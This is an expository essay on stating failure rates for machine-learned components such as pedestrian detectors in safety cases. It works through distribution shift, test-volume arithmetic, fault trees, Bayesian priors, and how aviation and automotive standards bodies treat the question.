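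The wrong output was a prediction that the car would move, and the software kept it until too little distance was left to stop. One can call this a value failure, but nobody could have shown that the prediction was wrong until the car failed to move, since it might have driven on. Unlike with a missed pedestrian, a designer can add a monitor that compares the predicted position with the measured one a few frames later.

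## Can a failure rate be stated for a learned component?

Crash investigations can explain how particular wrong outputs led to harm, but engineers writing a safety case must also state how often such harm will occur. For hardware, they use failure rates. In the coverage calculation for the braking car, for example, each computer had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing during an hour's drive. Engineers disagree about whether they can state such a rate for the trained network on that computer.

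### Random and systematic failures

ISO 26262 derives from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, and both divide failures into random and systematic. Random hardware failures come from physical processes such as wear or radiation. Engineers can't predict when a particular memory chip will fail, but if they run 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours and five fail, they can estimate a rate of one failure in two million hours. They then combine the rates of all the parts in a system. For its most demanding safety level, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

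A systematic failure follows from a definite cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures can remove it. If the brake controller's code contains a mistyped constant, every car with that code fails in the same way in the same situation. The standards give such failures no rate and instead prescribe methods, such as reviews and tests, which become stricter as the possible harm increases. ISO 26262 treats all software failures as systematic.

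Like conventional software, a trained network normally makes the same mistake every time it is given the same frame, and only retraining or redesign helps. But its developers describe its quality with an error rate, and nobody expects them to remove every cause of error. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) argues that such software has both random and systematic errors. It adds that if software standards recognised this, an acceptable error rate would become part of a network's specification, as it is for hardware.

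### Where the randomness comes from

A failure rate can be meaningful even if the network itself does nothing at random, because the road supplies the randomness. Let *Q*(*x*) be the probability that the next input is *x*, and let *w*(*x*) be 1 if the network gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

P(next output is wrong) = Σ *Q*(*x*) *w*(*x*)

Training fixes *w*, but *Q* depends on where and when the car drives. The same formula gives a failure rate for hand-written programs, and Knight and Leveson measured such rates for their 27 versions. Developers of ordinary software try to correct every mistake they find, but developers of a detector release it knowing that it will miss some people, so a designer needs to know how many.

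The objection to a rate is that *Q* changes, and that the test set may not have matched it in the first place. In this invented example, the network stays the same and only the mix of pedestrians differs:

| Pedestrian | Chance of a miss | Share of test encounters | Share on a new route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By day | 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 80% |
| At night | 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 18% |
| Pushing a bicycle at night | 1 in 2 | 0.1% | 2% |
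| Misses per 10,000 encounters | | 5.6 | 102 |

The miss rate on the new route is 18 times the rate measured in testing. If the test set had included no one with a bicycle, the testers would have measured about 0.6 misses per 10,000 encounters and could not have detected the problem from their results.

The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives a real example from medicine. Developers often train an imaging system on data from a university hospital, and it then makes more errors in a hospital with a different mix of patients. Training usually minimises the average error, which favours common cases at the expense of rare ones, so the error rate rises when the rare cases become common.

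The report recommends listing the scenarios a system may meet and measuring the error rate in each. With the three miss rates in the table, a designer could calculate the overall miss rate for any route by changing the shares. But this works only for scenarios on the list. The report also points out that engineers can test a detector of unfamiliar objects only with objects they already know about, so they have to assume that these represent the ones it will meet later. Nobody can test that assumption before deployment.

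In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) rejects component failure rates for AI. Khlaaf argues that software failures come from the design, as when two parts of a program access a shared variable at the wrong moment. Measuring these failures as if they were random, Khlaaf says, is technically infeasible and does not help engineers find the flaw. Khlaaf therefore considers FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for AI, whereas Salay and colleagues apply FMEA to networks without difficulty.

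The point about finding flaws is a good one, since an engineer can't tell from a rate of 5.6 misses per 10,000 that about 90% of the misses involve bicycles. But an engineer can both measure the rate and look for causes. The claim of infeasibility is more convincing for general-purpose models, a main concern of Khlaaf's paper, because nobody has defined where people will use them, so *Q* is unknown. A pedestrian detector with a stated operational design domain has at least an approximate *Q*. Khlaaf recommends defining such domains for AI systems in general, and assigns likelihoods to whole hazards, though not to components.

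### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose the testers do have a perfectly representative sample. If the network fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

The same rule applies to hours of driving if failures occur independently at a constant rate:

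| Claimed limit on failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one car driving day and night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes 3 billion hours of driving without a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 cars driving continuously. One failure raises the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. A car that only just meets the claim has a 5% chance of driving 3 billion hours without a failure, so it would probably fail the test. To have a 90% chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be about 1/28 of the claimed rate.

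Retraining makes a failure rate harder to state. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, point out that engineers cannot trace the effects of retraining in detail, so they have to validate the whole system again. Strictly, the count of failure-free hours then restarts from zero.

Counting video frames can make a test look larger than it is. At 20 frames per second, a million frames are only 14 hours of driving, and successive frames show nearly the same scene. If the detector gets every frame right, the rule of three appears to put an upper limit of 3 in a million on its error rate. But if each scene lasts ten seconds, the million frames contain 5,000 scenes, and the limit is closer to 6 in 10,000.

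Delseny and colleagues describe a much more demanding calculation. A theorem by Vapnik and Chervonenkis limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, the margin is

δ ≈ √(VC/*N*)

where VC measures the model's complexity and *N* is the number of training examples. For a VC of 100,000 and a margin of 10⁻⁵, *N* must be about 10¹⁵. At 20 frames a second, that is 1.6 million years of video, so Delseny and colleagues call the approach intractable in practice.

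However, this calculation uses only the training data. A separate test set avoids the problem, because the 3/*n* rule doesn't depend on the model's complexity. About 300,000 independent test images without an error would support a limit of 10⁻⁵, as long as the developers had not also used them to choose between networks. The developers would also have to show that the images represent the conditions on the road, which is harder.

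### From wrong frames to hazards

Suppose the tests show an error rate of 10⁻⁴ per frame. At 20 frames a second, the braking car's detector produces

20 × 3,600 × 10⁻⁴ = 7.2 wrong frames an hour

Some of these frame errors don't change what the car does, and the tracker fills in many isolated misses, so seven errors an hour do not amount to seven hazards an hour, whereas a brake unit that failed that often would be useless. The average also doesn't show whether the errors come singly or in long runs.

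Counting encounters with people or obstacles is more useful than counting frames. Delseny and colleagues consider a network that fails to recognise one obstacle in 1,000. In a city, where a car might meet an obstacle every minute, the network would fail 0.06 times an hour, or about once every 17 hours. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, it would fail once every 1,000 hours. The hourly rate therefore depends on the route as well as the network.

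Even a missed obstacle is not yet a hazard. For that, the designer needs three numbers:

hazards per hour = encounters that require braking per hour × P(miss lasts too long) × P(no other protection works)

If the car has to brake for someone once in ten hours, fails to detect one in 10,000 of these people in time, and has no other protection, the hazard rate is 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ × 1 per hour, or one hazard in 100,000 hours. Supporting the 10⁻⁴ miss rate takes 30,000 encounters without a dangerous miss. That would take 300,000 hours of ordinary driving, but testers can stage encounters on a track or in a simulator if they can show that the staged encounters are realistic.

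### Adding the network to a fault tree

A fault tree combines such numbers. Where any one of several rare events is enough to cause harm, it adds their probabilities, and where several must occur together, it multiplies them if they are independent. Suppose the same car also has a lidar safety layer that misses one person in 1,000, and that hardware failures cause a hazard once in ten million hours. The result depends heavily on how the engineers treat the network:

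| Treatment of the network | Network misses | Lidar misses, given that the network does | Calculated hazard rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systematic, so no number | Not included | Not included | 1 in 10 million hours |
| Error rate, independent of lidar | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9 million hours |
| Error rate, partly shared with lidar | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 900,000 hours |
| Assumed always wrong | Every time | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours |

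Engineers who don't assign the network a failure rate can still account for its failures in the safety case in two ways. They can leave the network out of the calculation and justify it by the quality of its development, as they do for ordinary software. The calculated rate then covers only hardware, although the network may be the larger danger. Or they can assume that the network is always wrong, as engineers who expect arbitrary failures would. This requires no knowledge of the network, but the lidar layer could then miss no more than one person in ten million if the contribution of missed people is to be as low as in the independent calculation.

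Engineers who use a failure rate also have to measure shared failures. If the lidar layer misses one in ten of the people the network misses, instead of one in 1,000, the hazard rate is about ten times as high. They also have to recalculate the fault tree when the car starts driving somewhere new.

Morikawa and Matsubara read the functional safety standards as prohibiting designs with an explicit probability of failing to meet a safety requirement, but they propose treating wrong outputs from redundant networks like component failures. Under their reading of ISO 26262, a combination of three or more independent faults counts as safe and needs no further measures. They suggest that three networks with different designs, data and development teams might qualify under this rule if all work independently.

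If each network misses one person in 1,000, independent networks would all miss the same person one time in a billion. With the overlap of 0.444 that Wen and colleagues give for traffic-sign networks, the probability is

0.444² × 10⁻³ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴

or 2 in 10,000, about 200,000 times higher. Three networks of that kind would not justify treating a shared miss as a safe fault.

### What earlier evidence can buy

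Since nobody can test for billions of hours, some engineers use Bayesian arguments, which treat probability as a degree of belief. They start with a prior, a distribution expressing their beliefs about the failure rate before testing, and update it with the test results. According to Delseny and colleagues, such an argument can extend a failure rate from a familiar context to a new one. They consider the degree-of-belief interpretation the most suitable for rare events, but want every safety analysis to state which interpretation of probability it uses.

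One simple prior has the same effect as *b* earlier hours without a failure. After *t* failure-free hours of testing, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below

3/(*b* + *t*)

If engineers test for a million hours and claim a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, their prior has to be equivalent to 2,999 million hours of testing, so the claim rests almost entirely on what they believed before the test. If the prior adds almost nothing (*b* is close to zero), then under the same model a car that has driven *t* hours without a failure has only an even chance of driving another *t* hours without one.

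A stronger prior can save a great deal of testing, but only if it excludes the right possibilities. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the rate is 10⁻⁹, and otherwise suspect a hidden gap in the training data that makes it much higher. They then test for 100,000 hours without a failure:

| Rate if there is a gap | Probability of a gap after the test | Expected failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
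| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0005% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3.9% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The test almost rules out a gap that would cause a failure every 10,000 hours. A gap that causes one every 100,000 hours could easily have gone undetected, and that possibility makes the expected failure rate nearly 400 times the one the engineers hoped for. A gap that causes one every million hours is almost as likely after the test as before.

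Prior evidence is most valuable when it concerns gaps too rare to appear in the test but common enough to matter. Thousands of staged encounters with people pushing bicycles could provide such evidence. The record of an earlier version can also help, but only to the extent that retraining has not created new gaps. Driving in one city, for however many hours, does not show how often the car will meet unfamiliar situations in another.

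### What regulators and standards bodies accept

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers both AI that performs a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI. Designers need a failure rate for the network mainly when it performs the safety function. As a technical report, TR 5469 provides information rather than requirements. A successor series, TS 22440, is to have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft of the examples on 11 April 2026. For cars, a draft of ISO/PAS 8800 includes a clause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments.

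The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) emphasises "learning assurance", meaning evidence about how developers chose the data and trained and tested the model. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI for comment until 12 August, updating the March 2024 issue. The agency had also proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to the rules for each area of aviation.

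In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA listed the evidence it expects from developers. They should show that their data are representative and that the model generalises to new data, connect this evidence to the aircraft's safety assessment, and watch for changes in the data after deployment. These requirements address the main objections to a failure rate, but the paper sets no rate and does not explain how to calculate one.

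The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. Their slides on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), keep the old distinction between hardware and software. In the slides, supporting hardware such as graphics processors has random failures, while a deployed model "is software and is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. But the slides also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of errors.

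The two statements are compatible if the error rate is part of the requirement. If the requirement allows a detector to miss one person in 10,000, the detector is correct software as long as it misses no more than that. It will still miss people, so the rest of the aircraft or car has to handle those errors. The slides do not address whether the permitted rate should also enter the fault tree.

The draft limits the standard's first issue to models that don't learn during operation, and to development assurance level C or below. Levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions whose failure has no effect on safety. By the usual targets for large aircraft, failures at level C may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and catastrophic failures no more than once in a billion. Demonstrating the level C target by testing takes 300,000 failure-free hours,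 which a large programme might manage, but demonstrating the catastrophic target takes 3 billion. The slides justify the limit more generally, as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. SAE and EUROCAE had planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but *WG-114*, EUROCAE's web page for the responsible working group, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

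The National Academies are the most critical, concluding in their 2025 report that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rely on statistical assumptions that give too little weight to rare events. They call for verified accuracy throughout the operational domain, with lower error rates in scenarios where mistakes do more harm. This standard allows for error rates in a learned component, but a single average rate is not enough to meet it. Testing each scenario separately also requires more data. If a catalogue contained 1,000 scenarios and a car could miss at most one person in 10,000 in each, testers would need 30,000 independent encounters without a miss per scenario, or 30 million in all.
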